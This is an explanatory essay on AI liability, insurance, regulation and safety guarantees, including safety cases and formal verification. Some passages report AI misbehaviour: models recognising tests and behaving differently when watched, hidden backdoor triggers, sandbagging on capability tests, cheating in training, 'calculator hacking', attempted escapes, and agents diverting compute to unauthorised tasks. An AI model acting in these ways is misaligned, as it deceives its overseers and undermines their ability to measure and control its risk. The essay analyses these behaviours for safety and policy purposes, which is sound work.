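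A government agency estimates how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts estimates how likely it is. The experts include the developers, who have the best information and a reason to understate the risk. To encourage honesty, Trout suggests a payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so an expert will usually expect the others to underestimate how common her own honest answer is. Honesty earns her the most only if she expects most of the others to be honest too.

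The scheme could also calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's answer. Developers could still agree to give low estimates, but each would have a reason to break the agreement and raise its competitors' fees. Trout would add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

Some of the money would go back into safety research through quadratic financing. The state tops up private contributions so that a project's total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. If four developers give a project $1 million each, it receives $16 million, whereas the state adds nothing to $4 million from a single developer. The formula favors research that several companies find useful, but a company could cheat by posing as several contributors.

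A fee equal to the whole expected loss would be $100 billion for a 0.1% chance of losing $100 trillion, more than the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its record share sale. At a 0.5% risk, the fee would be $500 billion. The developer in the example would refuse to pay this for a gain of $200 billion, even though society would gain $2 trillion from the deployment. As with damages, charging about a tenth of the expected loss would bring the developer's decision closer to the one that is best for society.

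A fee per training run also gives a developer no reason to delay deployment for more testing, because the fee is the same whether it deploys the system next week or tests it for another year. A separate charge for deployment would give it a reason to keep testing if the charge fell as evidence of the system's safety improved.

The harder problem is getting accurate estimates. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong, and their estimates of extinction risk differ widely. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing. A fee based on a poor estimate could still be better than the current fee of zero, provided that careless developers pay more than careful ones.

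### What nuclear power did

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without that coverage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which combined private insurance with a government indemnity and capped the industry's liability.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plant operators today cover the cost of an accident in two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whichever reactor failed. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for the rest.

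The shared second layer gives every operator a reason to watch the others. AI developers already have a weaker version of this incentive. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at any company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

But sharing the bill equally weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careless operator pays no more into the second layer than a careful one with the same number of reactors. In Tan's model of the race, a loss deters a developer only if it falls on the one that deploys, because a shared loss cancels out. An AI pool would therefore need to charge the company that caused the accident more than the others.

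The fee operators paid for the government indemnity was also crude, because it depended on a plant's maximum power. Trout points out that this could encourage them to design smaller plants but not to run them more carefully. A fee on AI developers based only on their computing power would have the same flaw.

The Act made it possible to build a nuclear industry and promised some compensation to people harmed by it. It is weaker evidence that liability can prevent disasters, because private companies had also needed a federal licence since Congress opened nuclear power to them in 1954, according to the Common Dreams article. The scale is also different, since $16 billion is less than 0.02% of the $100 trillion loss.

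### Insurance and Anthropic's prospectus

Insurance for AI developers was still very limited in late 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers feared very large court awards against young companies.

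Insurers are now writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary policies and selling separate AI cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. They did the same with cyberattacks, which older policies covered by accident because nobody had thought to exclude them. Insurers then added exclusions, and a specialised market grew up. This precedent is encouraging for ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, because insurers can learn from many similar claims, but they would have no such claims to learn from before a first catastrophe.

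Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that it may be unable to obtain some AI cover at all. This suggests that nobody is currently charging Anthropic for the full risk.

The prospectus also shows why waiting would be expensive for Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, the company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi puts Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450 billion, most of which it can't cancel. But its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning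 that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default.

If Anthropic withdrew all its models for three months, it would lose about $17 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate and still owe SpaceXAI more than $9 billion under contract. It has enough cash to afford this. Delaying one new model would cost much less, because customers could keep using the old ones.

On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe. He also said the money from the sale strengthened the company's resolve, and it does make a pause easier to survive. But thezvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic only to using outside evaluators, while any wider slowdown depends on the rest of the industry. Investors have no obvious way to enforce Amodei's broader promise, because the founders control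 most votes.

### Fines and voluntary promises

Legal penalties are small compared with what a developer could gain. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was $35 billion, so its maximum fine would be a little over $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is about what Anthropic earned every 24 minutes in the third quarter.

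These fines punish companies for breaking rules, such as a duty to report an incident, and don't have to match the harm from a catastrophe. A $1 billion fine gives a company good reason to write a safety report that costs a few million dollars, but little reason to give up a deployment worth $200 billion, because the fine would take away only 0.5% of the gain. Small fines can therefore help governments learn about the risk without making developers bear much of it.

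The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It carries no fines, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor may still find problems that managers would have missed, and a company that publicly breaks its word may damage its reputation. But neither effect is likely to be strong when a company most wants to deploy, since it could leave the accord.

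### Asking a court to act first

Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because the companies would stop before there was any harm to pay for.

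Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's admission about insurance. It also lists harms that have already happened, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and say they have had to divert their own money and staff from other work.

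States are taking similar action. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request is still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI pointed to its pause in training and asked for rules that cover the whole industry.

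A judge would have to weigh a disputed probability of disaster against large benefits to people who are not in court. The companies' warnings help show that they knew of the danger, but a chief executive's figure of 25% is only a guess. Past intrusions are easier to prove and could justify an order to secure test environments, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to stop an entire technology.

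### The federal bills

Congress could give that decision to an agency or a specialised court. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend the model, at the Commerce Department's request.

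The word "imminent" in the draft may matter more than its thresholds for harm, which are low by the standards of a catastrophe. A 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 trillion, a thousand times the draft's $1 billion limit, but a judge might reasonably decide that a loss with a 1% chance of happening isn't imminent. The draft also wouldn't cover slow damage to society from many deployments, because no single model would have caused it in one of the listed ways.

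The draft would also take some powers away from government. In June, the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, Commerce could no longer act alone, and no other agency could suspend a model. This would protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions but slow the government down in an emergency. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

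Independent evaluators would examine the companies and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A favorable evaluation could also weaken liability if courts accepted it as proof of the developer's care. That would be reasonable if the evaluation measured the risk well, but otherwise the developer would gain legal protection without becoming safer.

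Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Congress had passed none of these bills by late November, but the Democrats had just won control of it and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

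### Approval before deployment

The strongest argument for rules that apply before deployment is that they don't depend on anyone's ability to pay. A small start-up and a $2 trillion company would need the same permission. The Common Dreams article proposes a federal licence with independent testing, compensation funds and a power to order pauses that no computing contract could override. It cites medicines, aviation and nuclear power as fields that became safer under licensing. But regulators of medicines and aircraft can learn from failures, whereas a licence for advanced AI would have to prevent the first catastrophe.

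Opponents of licensing object that it delays good systems along with bad ones, and that some patients may die while a medical system is delayed. Liability lets a company deploy as soon as it is confident, which is better when the company can pay for the harm its mistakes cause. These are good reasons to require licences only for the few systems that could cause irreparable damage, and to leave diagnostic tools and customer-service chatbots to ordinary law.

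Established companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. They can afford lawyers and evaluators that a start-up can't, and Anthropic is a leader in the industry for which it wrote its draft. A rule that applies only above a high level of computing power would spare most small companies, but it wouldn't prevent the largest ones from influencing what counts as a dangerous model.

Regulators may also know too little to set good rules. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), an economic model from the Bank for International Settlements, gives an example of how a plausible rule could backfire. Companies in the model delegate computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. More diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone, but each investor treats that chance as fixed and so may invest too much. In a version with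 a single industry, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off under certain conditions.

With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and customers need both. If device makers add AI capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. This makes useful work more rewarding for the software industry's agents, and they divert less. In Pinter's example, total diversion falls, so a charge on AI capacity in the device industry would do harm. The effect disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

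Pinter also finds that spending more on checking the agents doesn't always help, because wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. Moving money from extra capacity to checking can work better. The results are theoretical, and Pinter chose realistic values partly by asking AI models for them. They give regulators a reason to be careful with general charges on AI, but they are a weaker objection to stopping a particular system that has failed its tests.

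Insurers, juries and the experts in Trout's survey would also have to estimate the risk. A licensing authority has one advantage over them in that it can refuse permission until the developer supplies the evidence, but it must then decide how much is enough.

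## What would count as a safety guarantee?

Before regulators can decide how much evidence is enough, they must know what it should establish. A safety guarantee defines a harm, sets an upper limit on its probability, states the assumptions under which that limit holds, and justifies the limit.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to control part of the national grid. The company might guarantee that the chance of the system blacking out more than 100,000 homes is below one in 10,000 per year. The conditions might be that demand and weather stay within listed ranges and that nobody tampers with the sensors. The grounds might be a computer-checked proof and a model of the grid that independent engineers have audited. Anyone who doubts the guarantee can look for mistakes in these conditions and grounds. For example, an engineer might remember a winter when demand went outside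 the listed range.

A statement that lacks one of the parts is weaker. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary doesn't specify a harm or a limit. A clean test record provides grounds, but someone still has to work out what limit it supports and in which conditions. A financial warranty determines who pays after a failure, and a rich company can offer one even for a product that fails often.

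A safety case can include a guarantee but doesn't have to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Under either definition, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

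### How many clean tests it takes

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand tests without a failure support a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million such tests. If the system fails once during those three million, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7 million.

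Even a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high for a popular product. A system that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day, which might be tolerable for rude answers but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon. In the earlier example, society should accept a risk of at most 0.2%. To show by testing alone that a year of use stays below that limit, the developer would need 1,500 years' worth of use without a failure (3 divided by 0.002).

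The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. A million miles gives about 63% confidence in that claim, and 95% confidence would take three million. But the result may no longer apply if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for whatever the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

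### When a system recognises the test

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the beginnings of real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in these tests with how often it did so after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2.

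They aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least three times in 100,000 replies. This helps find common faults before release, but the detection threshold is 30 times higher than a limit of one in a million.

The simulated conversations were also harder to recognise as tests. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's usual tests as tests 99.72% of the time, but the simulated conversations only 5.12% of the time. The model mistook real conversations for tests at a similar rate, 5.38%.

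Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises one, and it recognises 99.72% of them. Out of three million tests without a failure, only 8,400 would then show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real. The upper limit on its failure rate in such situations would rise from one in a million to about one in 2,800.

A model's failure rate in use could also be much higher than tests suggest. If the model misbehaves only after a trigger that never occurs in testing, such as a real bank payment going through, then no number of tests without that trigger can put an upper limit on the rate. Someone could also plant such a trigger, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a trigger can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it.

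### World model, specification and verifier

Theory can cover cases that nobody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want to make AI safer in a similar way, and call their approach "guaranteed safe AI".

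One approach to a safety guarantee has three components. A world model describes an AI system's surroundings mathematically and predicts the effects of the system's actions. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check. Without a world model, a verifier could prove that a grid controller never sends a command above 50 megawatts, but it couldn't prove that the controller's commands prevent blackouts.

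The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
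| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a reliable limit with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 provide what the paper considers a strong guarantee. At level 8, the tests come with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not covered. At level 9, the true probability of failure cannot exceed the calculated limit if the world model is right. A level 7 verifier would cover every input only if it ran forever, so a company that stops it after a month has no such limit to report. Dalrymple's ARIA thesis accepted methods from level 7 upwards, so part of a programme about quantitative guarantees could have met its own standard without producing a strong guarantee.

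A high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 world model (a simulator whose workings nobody understands) proves something only about the simulator.

### A grid controller, step by step

ARIA's programme listed balancing electricity grids among its possible demonstrations. A hypothetical power line that overheats above 100 megawatts shows how the three components work together. The line is carrying 80 megawatts, and the AI controller proposes sending 10 more.

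The engineers' world model allows demand on the line to differ from the forecast by up to 8 megawatts. It doesn't try to predict what each household will do, but allows any behaviour within that range, which is one of the ways Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for modelling people. The specification is that the line must never carry more than 100 megawatts. The verifier then checks the worst case:

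80 + 10 + 8 = 98

This is below 100, so the gatekeeper lets the command through. The proof covers every level of demand in the range, including values that nobody has tested. If the controller had tried to send 15 megawatts, the worst case would have been 103, and the gatekeeper would have blocked the command and switched to a simpler backup controller. A real grid has thousands of lines and far more complicated equations, but the proof would have the same structure.

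AI would do much of the work in Dalrymple's plan by helping experts write the world model, searching for proofs, and training the controller to be easier to verify. A separate, formally verified program would check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. But teams of people would still have to audit the world model, because a proof would apply to the real grid only if the model matched it.

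If demand turns out to be 12 megawatts above the forecast, the line carries 102 and overheats, even though the proof was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is proven safe for n steps will stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 90% chance of a safe year, even though the chance of failure within the model is zero. Keeping the yearly chance of failure to the promised one in 10,000 would require an ε below about one in a billion. To establish that from observation alone, engineers would need to watch the grid for about 30,000 years, by the 3/n rule.

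They don't have to rely on this one grid, because physicists have tested the laws of electricity in many other places. There is much less evidence about how customers behave in an emergency. Dalrymple's thesis mentions that a lockdown changes the pattern of electricity demand, so even a model of the grid may need to include epidemics.

### Safety cases

If nobody can write such a proof, a developer can still argue from a mixture of evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case more strictly than Feakins and her co-authors do. It requires the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. A safety case that showed this would contain a guarantee.

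The developer starts by describing everything it wants to deploy, and where. It then lists the outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about users and security. It then divides the deployment into parts, assesses the risk from each, and considers what the parts could do together.

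Clymer and his co-authors describe four types of argument for these assessments:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it could not do so with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

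They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. Arguments further down the list need evidence that is harder to get. Testers can support an inability argument by training a model to attempt a dangerous task and watching it fail. A trustworthiness argument requires evidence that the model isn't waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic has considered safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might be able to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities. Its developers can't rule out either possibility, so inability arguments would no longer work.

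On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models more safely. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should penalise models that cheat, and use partly trained models to search for gaps in the sealed environments where training takes place. They should also keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. According to thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve.

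OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Most of the proposed measures would reduce the risk without establishing how large it is, and the guidelines do not cover deployment. thezvi doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if safeguards stop it. This would also provide more data, because attempts are presumably more common than escapes.

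OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the company said it could not yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm, so it thought it responsible to train them without live internet access. In Clymer's terms, OpenAI's case for its training runs depends mainly on control.

### Targets in nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries do have numerical targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operating a reactor, and less than one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. American and European aviation rules require each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

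Regulators derived the aviation figure from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about 100 different faults could destroy an aircraft, so they divided that rate by 100 to get one per billion flight hours for each fault.

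Manufacturers can't confirm this figure through test flights, because they would need three billion hours of flying, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and one is enough to fly the plane, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But this holds only if the failures are independent, and one software bug could disable both computers at once. Aviation regulators therefore judge software by how rigorously engineers developed and checked it, rather than assigning it a failure rate.

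Experience with nuclear power also shows why independence matters. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is well above the American target, although many of the world's reactors never had to meet it. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out the backup power.

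The 0.1% in Clymer's paper is only an illustration, and it is more lenient than the nuclear and aviation limits. For a one-year deployment, it is ten times the American target for core damage. Spread over the hours of that year, it is more than 100 times the aviation limit for one type of failure, though an AI catastrophe could be far worse than a plane crash. Clymer and his co-authors recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes. But a threshold for each system does not limit the total risk, because 50 independent systems at 0.1% each would have an almost 5% chance of at least one catastrophe.

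AI companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the harm precisely, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, a standard that sets no maximum probability.

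Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards when a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. A capability threshold can be a good way to decide when a developer needs a guarantee, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm.

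### Three systems compared

The four parts give different results for three systems that a company might describe as safe:

| | Grid controller with a proof | General assistant with good test results | Design tool proven to work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm excluded | Overloaded power lines | Bad answers of the kinds that testers looked for | Molecules that don't match the request |
| Limit | Zero in the model, higher in reality | About 3/n | Zero in the model, higher in reality |
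| Conditions | Demand and equipment stay within the modelled range | Use resembles the tests | The chemical model is accurate |
| Grounds | A proof and an audited world model | Clean tests | A proof and an audited chemical model |

The controller has a guarantee against overloads if the engineers allow for errors in their model. The assistant's guarantee covers only fairly common faults in familiar kinds of conversation. Its test results might justify using it to answer customers' questions, but they don't show that it won't contribute to a catastrophe.

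The design tool's guarantee excludes some harm, but not misuse. A chemist can use the tool to find a molecule that blocks an enzyme in a tumour, but a poisoner can use it just as well to find one that blocks an enzyme people need to breathe. The tool's proof is valid in both cases. A specification that covered misuse would help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how harmful the molecules from automated medical research may be, and building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Those synthesisers would be guaranteed against misuse, but only for the pathogens on their list.

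### What a valid proof leaves open

A specification can also cover the right harm but describe it badly. Suppose the grid controller must keep costs down without ever cutting off more than 100,000 customers. It could cut off a large hospital to save money, because the hospital counts as one customer. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure that describes something well often stops doing so once someone optimises for it. The better a system is at optimising, the more accurate its specification has to be. People also have to agree on what to put in the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the acceptable level of risk to collective deliberation.

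An error in the world model can survive careful checking if everyone who checks it shares the same mistaken assumption. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not adequately considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once, which rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed. The computer can also differ from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Monitors can catch some of these errors while the system is running, but only if the engineers know which assumptions to watch.

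Several systems can also cause damage together while each stays within its own limits. Suppose ten companies charge large batteries through the same 100-megawatt line, and each company's controller comes with a proof that the company will never draw more than 15 megawatts. If all ten charge at full power when electricity becomes cheap, they draw 150 megawatts and the line fails, even though every proof is correct.

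The grid operator could prevent this by setting a limit for the whole line and requiring every controller to stay within it. It can do so because it knows what the line can carry and decides who connects to it. Nobody has a comparable model of the labour market, or the authority to limit every AI system that affects it.

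## Can guarantees be given for the most capable systems?

Engineers can give strong guarantees for small programs and for some machines whose physics they understand well. Nobody has given one for a general-purpose AI that can write software, answer almost any question and act on the internet. Even the researchers most hopeful about guarantees mostly plan to check what such a system does, without proving anything about how it thinks.

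### What engineers have proven so far

One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the computer. A bug in it can expose everything else. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter about ARIA's programme, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would take about 29,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because, as Ammann writes in the programme's thesis, proof effort has scaled poorly with a system's size.

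From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which put verified software into real vehicles. Expert red teams could not break the flight-control software, even on a manned helicopter. Their failure is evidence that the proofs alone could not provide, because an attacker can exploit whatever the engineers forgot to model.

However, a vehicle can fail even if its software works as designed. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure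 rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary programs because nobody writes their rules by hand. Researchers hold competitions to prove properties of them, typically that no small change to an image can change the label a network gives it. Many of these networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A verifier has to consider both cases for each unit whose behavior it can't determine in advance. Ten such units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

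Verifiers avoid this by calculating a safe range that covers many cases at once. They split the range only where it is too wide to settle the question. The method works best on networks far smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Keeping a label the same is also a much simpler property than ensuring that nobody gets hurt.

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes software that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and converted the network's method into a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the network's training data. The proof covers only the program, so a user would have to run it instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and the abilities of a leading language model may not have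 a short description that anyone could extract.

### Proofs that are hard to find and easy to check

Verification could become much easier because checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, finding a safety certificate may take an enormous search, but a small, simple program can check it.

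Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level. Each minute it corrects at least a tenth of any error, while unpredictable inflow adds up to 0.5 centimetres. The certificate is the claim that an error of 5 centimetres or less will never grow beyond 5. In the worst case, the error after one minute is

0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5

This is still within the limit, so the same calculation covers every later minute. A stricter limit of 4 centimetres would fail the check, because the worst case would then be 4.1 centimetres.

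For a power grid run by a neural network, the safe region might have thousands of dimensions, and nobody could describe it by hand. Researchers can instead train a second network to propose the region. If the checker finds a state that breaks the rule, they use that state to retrain the second network. Ammann calls the results neural certificates and wants ARIA's tools to store them alongside their world models.

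As with the proofs in Dalrymple's plan, nobody has to trust the AI that searches for a certificate. A clever AI might still exploit a bug in the checker, and Ammann suggests verifying proof checkers themselves. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies could also use such a checker in training. A model can cheat on a programming test by writing code that works only on the test cases, but this is much harder if it has to prove that its code works in every case.

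### What AI systems can already prove

AI now writes software much faster than people can verify it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying that much code by hand would take about 46 person-years.

AI has also become much better at writing proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year.

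Some of this skill carries over to software. Ammann's letter describes a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, for which ordinary AI models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded in 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Failures are fairly harmless because the checker rejects the program and nobody uses it, but they limit what AI can build alone. If a system has 20 parts and a model has an 82% chance of verifying each one, the model will verify all 20 at the first attempt only about 2% of the time.

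In early 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean. Almost every computer uses this library to compress files. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that didn't shrink files at all would also satisfy it, so someone still has to think of all the properties that matter.

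A proof about software is easier than one about the physical world because it starts from complete rules. A programming language defines what each instruction does, and engineers build computers to follow those definitions. In mathematics, the computer only has to work correctly when it is used to check the proof. In a hospital, by contrast, someone has to measure the starting conditions and approximate the biology, and the staff may change their habits once they know how the system works.

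### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme gives some idea of how far people who believe in guarantees have got. Under the original plan, some researchers would build mathematical tools, others would train AI to use them, and a third group would test the resulting gatekeeper in industry. ARIA (2025) estimated that full deployment in areas such as energy, transport and healthcare could be worth billions of pounds. In April of that year, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine UK teams would work on applications.

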